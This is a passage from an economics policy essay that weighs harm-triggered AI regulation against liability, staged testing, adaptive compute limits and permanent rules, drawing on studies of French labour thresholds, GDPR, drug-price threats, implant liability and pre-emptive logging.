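A trigger could charge developers for the damage they have done instead of requiring a withdrawal, which would work much like liability. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability performs better than bans on research or use in many cases. The model has two competing versions of a technology, either of which may prove harmful, and scientists who can improve them. Suppose a version does 1.5 units of harm and each improvement adds 1 unit to its value. After one improvement, it does more harm than good, but after two it is worth using. A ban on research would prevent the second improvement, whereas a developer who must pay for the harm has a reason to hold the version back after the first improvement and keep working on it.

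This conclusion holds only if the harm is modest. Gans assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of a single improvement and that its probability is at most one half. The expected harm therefore never exceeds the value of one improvement, so trying the technology is worthwhile on average from the start. Gans also assumes that sectors can switch freely between versions. The result may well hold for a product that makes costly mistakes, but it gives little support for relying on liability to deal with catastrophes.

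Liability also works less well when developers and regulators disagree about the risk, because even a high charge for realised harm does little to deter a company that is sure no harm will occur. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a charge equal to the damage gives developers the right incentives if everyone holds the same beliefs. But suppose a product would earn 10 and might do damage of 100. Society puts the chance of damage at 20%, so it expects damage of 20 and would rather keep the product off the market. The developer puts the chance at 5%, so it expects to pay 5 and releases the product.

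Limited liability causes a similar problem even when the two sides agree on the risk. If the charge can't exceed the product's revenue of 10, a developer who accepts the 20% estimate expects to pay only 2. A government could instead tax the expected damage in advance, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that the right tax depends on what the developer privately believes. The developer can therefore lower the tax by pretending to be more worried. A trigger that imposes a charge after harm has the same weaknesses as liability, and it deters the most confident developers least.

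Somebody also has to look for the harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study a regulator who can act only once a product is on the market. Before then, the firm divides its resources between developing the product and investigating its harms, and whatever it discovers becomes public. If the harm is known, the regulator can fine the firm or ban the product. If not, the regulator can investigate and may be able to ban the product as a precaution.

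Figueroa and colleagues find that the rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently also remove the firm's reason to investigate. When expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that finds harm only exposes itself to a fine. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans these products. Evidence might help the firm avoid a ban, but the fine would then take all its profit. To encourage firms to investigate, the government has to accept some bad decisions later, for instance by letting the regulator ban products without proof even when expected harm is small, or by capping fines when it is large.

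If a harm trigger's indicator depends on evidence that developers produce, a developer who stays ignorant helps keep the trigger inactive. This is less of a worry for indicators that a government measures itself, such as the unemployment rate. The problem also arises mainly with products whose characteristics are fixed, because a developer who can repair a fault cheaply has more reason to look for it.

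### Testing on a few people before deciding

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that when uncertainty about the harm is high, the regulator first limit the product to a small number of users, then use the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. When uncertainty is low, they recommend allowing a full release at once. The policy works even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes, because the regulator sets the number of users directly instead of relying on the developer's reaction to a tax.

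The size of the test depends on how quickly a larger sample brings information. Let κ be the number of users who would reveal the product's effects with certainty, and suppose that a test on m users does so with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is below 1. The first few users are then the most informative, so some testing is always worthwhile if the product may turn out to be worth releasing. The best number of users is

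m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the whole population, and Λ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the immediate net harm of letting one more person use the product. If α is one half, doubling Λ quadruples the best test size, up to the maximum. An unregulated developer would usually test on too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to others and is more optimistic about the results.

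Staged testing exposes fewer people than a harm trigger does before anyone knows whether the product is harmful, but it delays the benefits for everyone else even if the product is harmless. It is most useful when κ is small. If the harm appears only when nearly everybody uses the product, κ is close to N and the test is almost a full release. Some effects also take years to develop, so a short test can mislead. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting short-run harm differ from long-run harm, and some uncertainty remains even after a successful test.

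They treat irreversible release as a special case in which testing has no value, so the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. This is too pessimistic for many purposes, because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which removes every use the information might have had. In Gans's model, the people in an irreversible trial are stuck with the technology, but what the trial reveals can still protect everyone who has not yet adopted it.

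Regulators already use staged testing outside AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. For AI, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026 and meant to reveal risks before wider use. This example shows that a developer may choose a limited release without a law requiring it, but not that other developers would do so or would choose the right size of test.

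### Limits that move with the regulator's knowledge

The developer and the regulator both see the results of staged testing in this form. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer who learns privately as research advances and a regulator who does not know what the developer has learned or could learn. Research is irreversible in their model, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. The regulator looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the developer might learn.

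The best such policy combines a fixed tax for taking part with a hard limit on how far the research may go. Because the tax does not rise as the research advances, it gives a developer who receives bad news no reason to continue or to stop early. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which each stage that passes without a disaster makes the developer slightly more hopeful, just enough to justify continuing, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. In some of their examples, a policy without a hard limit can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

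If the regulator learns too, the limit should loosen as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and tighten as it becomes more worried. For AI, the limit might apply to the amount of computation used in training, one of the measures of progress that Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest. Their limit should respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, because a developer has little reason to report its beliefs truthfully. A regulator therefore needs experts who can form an independent view.

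Like Skladany's limit on energy use, an adaptive limit applies from the start, so it can reduce innovation even if the harm never occurs. The reasoning also depends on a worst-case assumption about what developers learn. A government that expects them to discover most dangers in time could set a looser limit or rely on a trigger, but the outcome would be worse if that expectation is wrong.

Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that liability could replace the limit, because developers may be unable to pay for a disaster and the harm may become clear only in the far future. They cite the financial industry, where limited liability has encouraged managers to take excessive risks. When they add capped charges that depend on the outcome, the conflict between developer and regulator shrinks but does not disappear.

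### Which AI harms fit which assumption

Job losses come closest to Gans's case of learning from use. They depend on how employers across the economy adopt AI, so a small test provides little evidence about total employment, and κ is close to the whole population. They are only partly reversible, since a company that has automated a department may not rehire its staff. In Gans's terms, unemployment benefits reduce d but do not undo the adoption. Job losses are still a fairly good case for a harm trigger, provided the benefits arrive before people lose their homes or skills.

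Schools also learn the effects of AI by using it, but AI is harder to withdraw there. Acemoglu and Lensman give this as an example of irreversibility, since schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A trial in some schools would limit the number of pupils affected, but it would have to last for years. Gans notes that AI may at first demotivate students by making it harder to assess them, and later help them through personalised teaching, so a government that acted on early results could restrict something useful.

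Some errors in medical or hiring tools are easier to find before release, and a supplier can usually withdraw a faulty product. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well where test conditions resemble those in use, as with drugs and building codes. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A test might show that a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but not how applicants will rewrite their CVs once most employers use it. For this kind of harm, testing before release and a trigger afterwards can work together.

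Staged testing or a capability trigger suits biological weapons and large cyberattacks better than a harm trigger does, because testers can look for the dangerous capability before release. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption fits when the research itself creates dangerous knowledge, because withdrawing the product would not remove that knowledge.

How a company releases a model also affects which assumption applies. The company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), it can't recall the copies. In Gans's example where the damage is four times the benefit, that difference alone would lower the highest acceptable probability of harm for a full release from 39% to 15%.

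## What rules already in force cost innovation

In the worked example, the rule cost 10 per period in lost innovation, and a perfect trigger came out 6 cheaper than the permanent rule. That advantage shrinks as the rule's cost falls. If the rule costs c per period and the other figures stay the same, the permanent rule costs 2c and a perfect trigger costs 12 + 0.2c. The trigger is cheaper only when c is above about 6.7. Below that, the government should impose the rule at once, even if the trigger would be perfect. Supporters of triggers therefore need to show that unconditional rules have a large cost, not just that they always have some cost.

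### French firms with 49 employees

French law requires firms with at least 50 employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studied the effect using tax and patent records for 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms with a patent drops suddenly just below 50 employees. Above 50, the share rises more slowly with size than it does among smaller firms.

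Firms near the threshold might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rules, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how exporters respond when foreign demand for their products grows. On average, a 10% larger market leads to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees respond significantly less, as if they were reluctant to grow.

To estimate the cost to the whole economy, the study treats the duties as a tax on profit at rate τ. In its model, the slope of innovation against size above the threshold, divided by the slope below it, equals

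(1 − τ)^(1/(η−1))

where η measures how steeply research costs rise as a firm tries to innovate more. The measured ratio is 0.949. Earlier research suggests an η of 1.5, which makes the exponent 2 and the tax about 2.6%. A tax of that size lowers innovation by 5.7%, cuts annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%, and reduces welfare by the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption. A fairly small burden on profit therefore has a larger effect on innovation.

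These figures are uncertain. The loss of innovation is 9.2% if η is 1.3 and 2.9% if η is 2. Statistical error in the two slopes matters even more. A quarter of the simulated estimates are below about 1%, and a quarter are above 10%.

The firms seem to have given up mainly small improvements, since Aghion and colleagues found almost no effect on the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most. Allowing for the lower value of these improvements reduces the estimated loss of innovation only slightly, to 5.3%, because they are still worth something. The duties also shifted research towards automation, which lets a firm grow without hiring. The 2.2% is the loss before counting what employees gain from the rule, such as better insurance and more say in how the firm is run.

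Labour laws do not always reduce innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite research on US states which found that limits on dismissal increased it. One explanation is that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten to fire them and keep the gains. In Spain, by contrast, innovation rose after the government relaxed a labour rule that depended on firm size.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

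The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

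The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so the apps that were never launched matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so a cost that deterred half of the new apps also deterred nearly half of the future successes. The success of AI products may be just as hard to predict.

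Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, by 32%. This assumes that developers cannot predict at all which apps will succeed. If they can predict this slightly, as the figures on successful apps suggest, the loss is 17.5%. If success is unpredictable but apps are much closer substitutes for one another than the study estimates, the loss is about 13%.

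Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control group and that Google was clearing out its store at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must meet newer technical standards, and then removed many that developers had not updated. Over 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March 2018, well before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no similar drop in 2018.

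Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave Google's store as apps requesting none. The privacy law could explain this, but so could Google's clean-up, which was removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. The evidence on new apps is stronger, because their number halved in Apple's store too. But the decline began before the law took effect, and a maturing market could have slowed entry in both stores at once. The law probably deterred many new apps, but the study can't establish how many.

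The law also improved privacy somewhat. The share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues use other research on what people would pay for privacy to value the improvement at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user a year, against a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps. With the 17.5% estimate, the loss would be about $16, still more than the gain.

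But they place little trust in their dollar figures, because they had no good way to measure how users respond to prices. They also note that a market with free entry can produce more apps than are worth developing. If consumer surplus before the law was less than 28% of their estimate, there were already too many apps, and having a few less would have saved more in development costs than users lost.

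### The EU AI Act

Nobody can yet measure how much the most demanding part of the EU's AI Act slows innovation, because it has not taken effect. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council gave final approval to an amending law on 29 June 2026, according to a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed the rules for many of these systems to 2 December 2027, according to a briefing from the law firm Orrick (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

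A delay agreed five weeks before a deadline also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, because they have already paid for work that competitors who bet on a delay can postpone. If this happens often, companies learn to prepare late.

The Commission had first proposed something closer to a contingency trigger. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the rules would have started once technical standards or guidelines were ready, and by a set date at the latest. This trigger depended on regulators being ready rather than on harm occurring. Such a condition avoids the waste of making companies comply before anyone has told them in detail how to.

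Most published cost figures are forecasts of what simpler rules would save, and they come mainly from the European Commission, which was promoting the changes. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings at up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reports a figure of up to €6.055 billion from the Commission's supporting documents. Both figures cover a package that also changes data and cybersecurity law, so neither is an estimate of what the AI Act costs. The trade publication eeNews Europe reports expected savings of €225 million a year from simpler documentation for smaller firms.

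The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). It argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings and that the proposals came without a comprehensive assessment of their impact.

Even €6 billion, spread over four years, is only about 0.01% of the EU's annual output. The rules could still harm innovation, because paperwork is only part of a rule's burden. In the French study, most of the damage came from research that firms chose not to do, which an estimate of administrative costs would have missed.

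### California's SB 53 and the opportunity-cost argument

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, imposes lighter duties. Developers of the models that require the most computing power must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. No developer needs the state's permission to release a model.

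The cost depends mainly on staff. If, for illustration, a company needed 20 people at $500,000 each to comply, the $10 million total would be 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The extra cost would be lower for companies that already published similar frameworks voluntarily. A company just under the threshold might limit its growth to stay there, as French firms did at 49 employees, but one whose revenue is growing quickly has little reason to.

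The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI laws impose opportunity costs as well as compliance and administrative costs. It says companies forgo output in the short run, and some products are never developed in the long run. Cato considers state laws that regulate AI models themselves the greatest danger. It criticises Colorado's law for requiring developers and users of AI to identify and reduce possible harms in advance. It views Utah's law more favourably because it clarifies how existing law applies and offers companies targeted relief from regulation.

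The missing apps are a good example of a real opportunity cost. But Cato argues against the state laws without measuring what they cost. It cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2–10%, which indicate how much is at stake but not how much of that gain a given law would prevent. If AI adds 5% to a state's output and a law prevents a hundredth of that gain, the law costs 0.05% of output. If it prevents a fifth, the cost is 1%. Cato accepts that some regulation does not halt innovation, so its argument has to be tested one law at a time.

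### When a safety rule helps developers

Some rules may leave developers better off. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race to develop powerful AI. A developer who skips safety work moves s times as fast but loses everything with probability p. If the race is short and the prize is large, the direct cost of safety work hardly matters. When everyone skips it, each developer's average payoff is s(1−p) times what it would be if everyone were careful. Being careful is therefore better for developers as a group when

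p > 1 − 1/s

A single developer faces different incentives. Against a careful rival, a careful developer gets half the prize and a careless one gets all of it. Against a careless rival, a careful developer gets nothing and a careless one gets half. Adding up the two cases, carelessness brings three times as much, as well as arriving s times as fast. In the model, careful development spreads without a rule only when

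p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two cut-offs are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of disaster | Best for developers as a group | What they choose | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip safety work | Skip it | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Do safety work | Skip it | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Do safety work | Do it | None |

Enforcing safety raises the average payoff by a third when the chance of disaster is 50%, but lowers it by about a quarter when the chance is 10%. Han and colleagues find that in longer races, society also does better by encouraging risk under some conditions.

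The cut-offs look high because welfare in the model means the developers' average payoff. If a disaster also does harm to the public worth ten times what the developer stood to win, the lower cut-off falls from 33% to 3%, and a rule that seemed harmful to innovation becomes worthwhile at quite small risks.

A rule's effect also depends on whom it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In a simple version, each unit of safety adds 2 to the product's revenue, which the two companies share equally, and improving safety by x units costs a company x². Without a rule, each company adds half a unit and makes a profit of 0.75.

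Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.8 in the final product but applies the rule only to the specialist. The model's builder can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.8 anyway. Safety falls from 1 to 0.8, and the specialist loses most of its profit. If the regulator instead requires a safety level of 1 from the builder and 2 in the final product, both companies earn more than they did without a rule.

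| Required of builder | Required of final product | Actual safety | Builder's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 5 | No product | 0 | 0 |

Both companies gain from the well-placed rule because it commits them to investing more in safety. Each had been investing too little, since a company that improves safety pays the whole cost but receives only half of the extra revenue. Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring is common across a wide range of conditions and can also occur when the companies choose performance as well as safety.

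The mutual gain in this example depends on customers paying more for a safer product. That is plausible for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but less so for protection against biological weapons, since most of the people protected are not customers. The regulator must also get the required safety level roughly right. A requirement of 3 in the final product returns profits to their starting point, and at 5 neither company takes part. Neither model has been tested against real data on AI companies, so they show how a rule could help developers but not how often one does.

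### From reporting duties to bans

A reporting duty like SB 53's imposes a mostly fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb, and it keeps no product off the market. Rules on how companies must build or operate their products, such as the GDPR, can hinder innovation much more because they discourage newcomers whose success nobody can foresee. A safety standard may benefit developers if set at one level and drive them out if set at another. While a ban lasts, society loses all of the product's value, and it gains nothing in return if the product is harmless.

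Cheaper rules usually prevent less harm, so the comparison with a trigger has to take both into account. If a rule prevents a share v of the harm in each period it is in force, a perfect trigger is cheaper than the permanent rule when

c/v > pH/(2−p)

In the worked example, the right-hand side is again about 6.7. The next table applies this to three invented rules. Having no policy costs 24.

| Rule | Cost per period | Share of harm prevented | Permanent rule | Perfect trigger |
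|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.1 | 5% | 23.0 | 23.4 |
| Rules on development and use | 3 | 50% | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Ban | 30 | 100% | 60.0 | 18.0 |

A permanent ban is by far the worst policy in the table, but the same ban with a trigger is as good as any other. For the two cheaper rules, a trigger saves too little to make up for the delay in protection. A government could also require reporting from the start and have a trigger activate the ban.

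## How a policy that has not been activated affects innovation

Companies have to invest before they know whether a trigger will activate, so they count the cost of the response in proportion to its likelihood. If the response would cost a project L, and the investor puts the chance of activation at π, the project is worth starting only when

expected profit without the trigger > π × L

Investors decide based on their own estimate of the probability that the policy will be activated. If they put it at 20%, the project does not go ahead, even if officials privately put it at 2%.

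### A 20% chance of a levy

Suppose a company can spend 100 on developing an AI product that will bring in 150 and cost 40 to run, for a profit of 10. A legislature then adopts a trigger that would impose a levy of 60 on the product if harm occurs. If the chance of activation is 20%, the expected cost of the levy is 12. The company now expects a loss of 2, so it drops the project. Users lose the product even if the harm never occurs and the levy is never charged.

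The effect on innovation depends heavily on the form of the response. A company owes a usage tax, such as a charge on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), whether or not it has recovered its development costs. A profits tax that lets the company deduct those costs takes only part of its gain. A ban eliminates everything the product would have earned. The table is based on the assumption that the trigger activates, if at all, before the product earns anything.

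| Response | Loss if activated | Expected profit at a 20% chance | Chance above which the project is not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | – |
| 50% tax on profit | 5 | 9 | None |
| Usage tax of 60 | 60 | −2 | 17% |
| Ban | 110 | −12 | 9% |

The profits tax appears almost harmless in this example only because the product's success is unrelated to activation. A trigger based on job losses would probably activate when AI works very well, which is also when AI companies earn the most. Suppose the product fails four times in five and otherwise earns 550, still earning 110 on average. If the trigger activates exactly when the product succeeds, a 50% tax takes 225 of the 450 profit, while the company bears the whole loss of 100 when the product fails. The expected profit of 10 becomes an expected loss of 35, and any tax rate above about 11% would make the project unprofitable. Investors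 who rely on a few large successes to pay for many failures would be affected most.

A trigger can also delay projects that it doesn't stop. If the chance of the usage tax is 10%, starting the original project now brings an expected profit of 4. But if the company would know after a year whether the trigger will activate, it can wait and invest only if there will be no tax, for an expected profit of 9. It will therefore wait unless the delay costs more than 5. A government that keeps its own option open makes companies' option to wait more valuable.

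### Threats that nobody carried out

The most direct evidence comes from policies that threatened an industry but never took effect. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Health Security Act, which would have limited the prices of new breakthrough drugs, but Congress never passed it. *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending* (Golec, Hegde and Vernon, 2005) examines 111 drug and biotechnology companies. Shares in the 25% of companies that did the most research for their size fell by an average of 60% during 1992 and 1993.

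The bill may not have caused all of that fall, so Golec and colleagues examined how each company's share price responded to surprise news about the bill. Companies whose shares fell more on this news later spent less on research than expected. Research spending in 1994 was 5.3% below its expected level, or about $1 billion in 2004 prices, although the abstract of the revised version gives the reduction as $1.6 billion.

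The drug company AstraZeneca helped fund the study. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Health Care Reform Affects Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (1994) concluded that enacting the bill would not seriously affect drug research. If both the study and the report are right, fear of the bill harmed drug research more than enacting it would have.

Chinese exports to the United States faced a longer-lasting threat. From 1980, the United States charged China the same low tariffs as most countries, but only conditionally. In the 1990s, Congress voted every year on whether to end this treatment, and the House voted to do so three times. If Congress had ended it in 2000, the average tariff on Chinese exports would have risen from 4% to 31%. The increase never happened, and the threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty,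 Trade, and Welfare*, estimate that removing the threat explains over a third of the growth in these exports from 2000 to 2005. They find the effect only in industries where exporters have to make investments they cannot recover, as one would expect if companies were waiting to see what Congress would do.

Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, object that the products facing the largest threatened tariff increases were also those whose tariffs had fallen most in 1980. Exporters take years to respond to a tariff cut, so much of the later export growth may have been a delayed response to the 1980 cuts. Most of the catching up in these products happened before China joined the World Trade Organization.

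But Alessandria and colleagues also find that the threat slowed trade considerably. In their model, exporters had made about a third of their adjustment to the 1980 tariff cut by 1985. Without the uncertainty, they would have made about 90% of it by then. They estimate that the chance of losing the low tariffs was above 70% for several years after 1980 and about 10% in the mid-1990s. The disagreement is therefore about when the threat mattered most. An AI company that must pay to train a model before it can sell anything is in a similar position to these exporters.

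### Jaw implants and heart valves

Liability resembles a harm trigger in that a company pays nothing until somebody alleges damage. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened when liability risk suddenly rose for suppliers of materials used in medical implants.

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw implants, which contained a polymer made by DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it over $40 million, or roughly $61,000 each. Even a one-in-a-million chance of being sued over an implant would therefore have an expected cost of about six cents, more than the roughly five cents DuPont earned from each one.

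DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves and pacemakers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, citing lawsuits as the main reason. Implants brought these suppliers so little revenue that leaving the market was easier than negotiating insurance and contracts with every buyer.

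To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where most of the product failures and lawsuits had occurred. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. From 1990 on, the average implant category had about 0.56 fewer patents a year, or 36% fewer, than if it had kept pace with the other devices. The decline grew as more suppliers withdrew.

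Foreign companies' implant patents fell much less, although these companies sold to the same US patients under the same liability laws. They had better access to foreign materials, which suggests that the decline came from difficulty getting materials rather than from patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued. Galasso and Luo also found no significant drop in the number of implant operations. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not decline, since most of their customers were in other industries. Innovation therefore fell mainly at companies that had not made the faulty product and were not the main targets of the lawsuits.

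In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials from liability if the material is not defective and they do not help design or make the implant. Over the next four to five years, implant patents recovered relative to patents for other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance. Patenting did not rise above its earlier path to make up for the missing years, so those inventions seem to have been lost rather than postponed.

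Gans cites the implant study as a warning that uncertainty about regulation could slow the adoption of AI. The comparison is imperfect because implant patients had already suffered harm and filed hundreds of lawsuits, while an inactive trigger is a milder threat. The closest AI parallel would be a large company that sells access to a general-purpose model and cuts off medical start-ups because they bring in little revenue and might expose it to a large penalty. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen.

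More liability does not generally mean less innovation, however, partly because liability creates demand for safer products. Galasso and Luo describe earlier work in which companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research, and their previous study found that medical-device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later study of lawsuits against device makers, found that companies introduced fewer new products in the affected categories but did not slow their patenting. But the damage can be large when an essential supplier has little to gain from staying in the market, as the implant case shows.

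### Landowners who cut their trees early

Companies can also respond to a trigger by preventing its condition from being met. The US Endangered Species Act restricts logging on private land if a protected species lives there. If the land has suitable trees but no protected animals, the owner can cut them down. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, examined whether owners in North Carolina cut their pines early to keep out the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old trees. Under the rules of the time, a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber.

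Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 forest plots in 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot. After they controlled for the trees' age, species and value, a 50-year-old stand had a 44% chance of being cut in that period if there were no colonies nearby, and a 51% chance if there were many within 15 miles. The effect was statistically significant when they counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within five.

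The extra cutting removed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of pine, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies in ideal conditions. The Act also protected trees where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not tell whether it saved more habitat than it destroyed. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees.

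The behaviour seems to depend on how heavy the restrictions are and how much owners know about them. In the 1990s, the government roughly halved the area that owners had to protect for each colony. It also introduced a "safe harbor" programme, under which owners who protected their existing woodpeckers faced no further restrictions if more arrived. A follow-up study by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in that decade. But when officials announced in 2006 that they were mapping habitat in the town of Boiling Spring Lakes, residents began felling mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

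An AI developer could similarly keep a capability trigger inactive by not testing for the dangerous capability, testing half-heartedly, or not reporting the result. Firms in Figueroa and colleagues' model likewise have little reason to investigate harm. If the indicator relied on employers' explanations, an employer could describe job cuts caused by AI as ordinary restructuring. These are inferences from how landowners behaved, not findings about AI companies.

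The inference is weaker because many owners lost little money by cutting early, since the most profitable age for felling these pines was only 30 to 35 years, whereas a developer that skips tests may release a faulty product or lose customers who want evidence of safety. Developers are most likely to evade tests that have no commercial use, such as tests of whether a model can help to make a weapon. Requiring independent testing would make evasion harder, as would an AI version of the safe harbor, covering developers who test thoroughly and report what they find.

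### When a threat makes companies safer

The prospect of regulation can also lead companies to prevent harm before the government acts. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements in which polluters cut emissions because they expect legislation if they refuse. If a law would cost a company 100 and has a 20% chance of passing, the company should accept any agreement that costs it less than 20 and removes the threat. Voluntary measures can be more flexible, so they may prevent more pollution than a law would for the same spending. But if the threat of legislation is weak, companies will agree only to small cuts.

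The same reasoning applies to a trigger if a company's own efforts make activation less likely. Suppose a company already sells a product that will earn 110, and a ban has a 20% chance of activating. Safety work that halves that chance would save the company 11 on average, so the company would do it at a cost of 8. With the usage tax of 60, the same work would save only 6, and the company would not do it. A harsher response therefore encourages more safety work on existing products, but it also deters more new products.

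The incentive is much weaker when the response applies to a whole industry. If it takes safety work by ten similar companies to halve the chance of a ban, each company's own work saves it only 1.1. None will spend 8, although all ten would gain if they all did. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) identifies this free-rider problem in voluntary agreements that cover an entire industry.

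Evidence from pollution control suggests that the threat of regulation can change how companies behave. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups as a measure of this threat and found that a greater threat led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. Members of such groups may also put pressure on companies as customers and neighbours, so the threat of a law may not explain the whole effect. In the metal-finishing industry, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, found no robust evidence that joining a voluntary government programme reduced emissions. But emissions fell as the threat of regulation rose, whether or not companies had joined. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the threat having had more effect than the programme.

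The threat of legislation can have good and bad effects at once. During the debate over the Health Security Act, 21 large drug companies promised to keep their price increases below inflation, hoping to persuade Congress that it didn't need to legislate. Patients benefited in the short run, but the fall in research spending may have left future patients with fewer new drugs. The Department of Justice also ruled that competition law prohibited the companies from coordinating in this way.

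### A published trigger compared with an unknown future law

Developers already face the possibility of new AI laws, so a trigger should be compared with that uncertainty rather than with a guarantee that no new laws will pass. Skladany expects a trigger to reduce the uncertainty, and companies sometimes accept regulation to get more certainty. AEI, for example, says Meta supports a federal law on children's apps partly to avoid the greater risk of many different state laws and court cases.

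Whether a trigger reassures investors depends on whether it replaces other possible laws or adds to them. Suppose that without a trigger, the company in the first example sees a 20% chance that a frightened legislature will ban its product, for an expected cost of 22. A trigger with a 20% chance of imposing the usage tax has an expected cost of only 12, so the company would be better off if the trigger removed all risk of a ban. But a legislature that has adopted a trigger can still pass a ban. If the tax and the ban never occur together, the trigger lowers the total expected cost only if it cuts the chance of a ban to below about 9%.

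The implant case partly supports published rules. Suppliers already had a strong defence under existing law, and DuPont won every trial, but suppliers still withdrew because defending lawsuits would be slow and expensive. A clear exemption was followed by a recovery. But the threatened US tariffs on Chinese goods point to a limit. Exporters could look up the exact tariff they would pay if Congress ended their low rates, yet the threat still discouraged them because they couldn't predict the vote. "Conditionality means uncertainty," a US toy company's chief executive said in testimony quoted by Handley and Limão.

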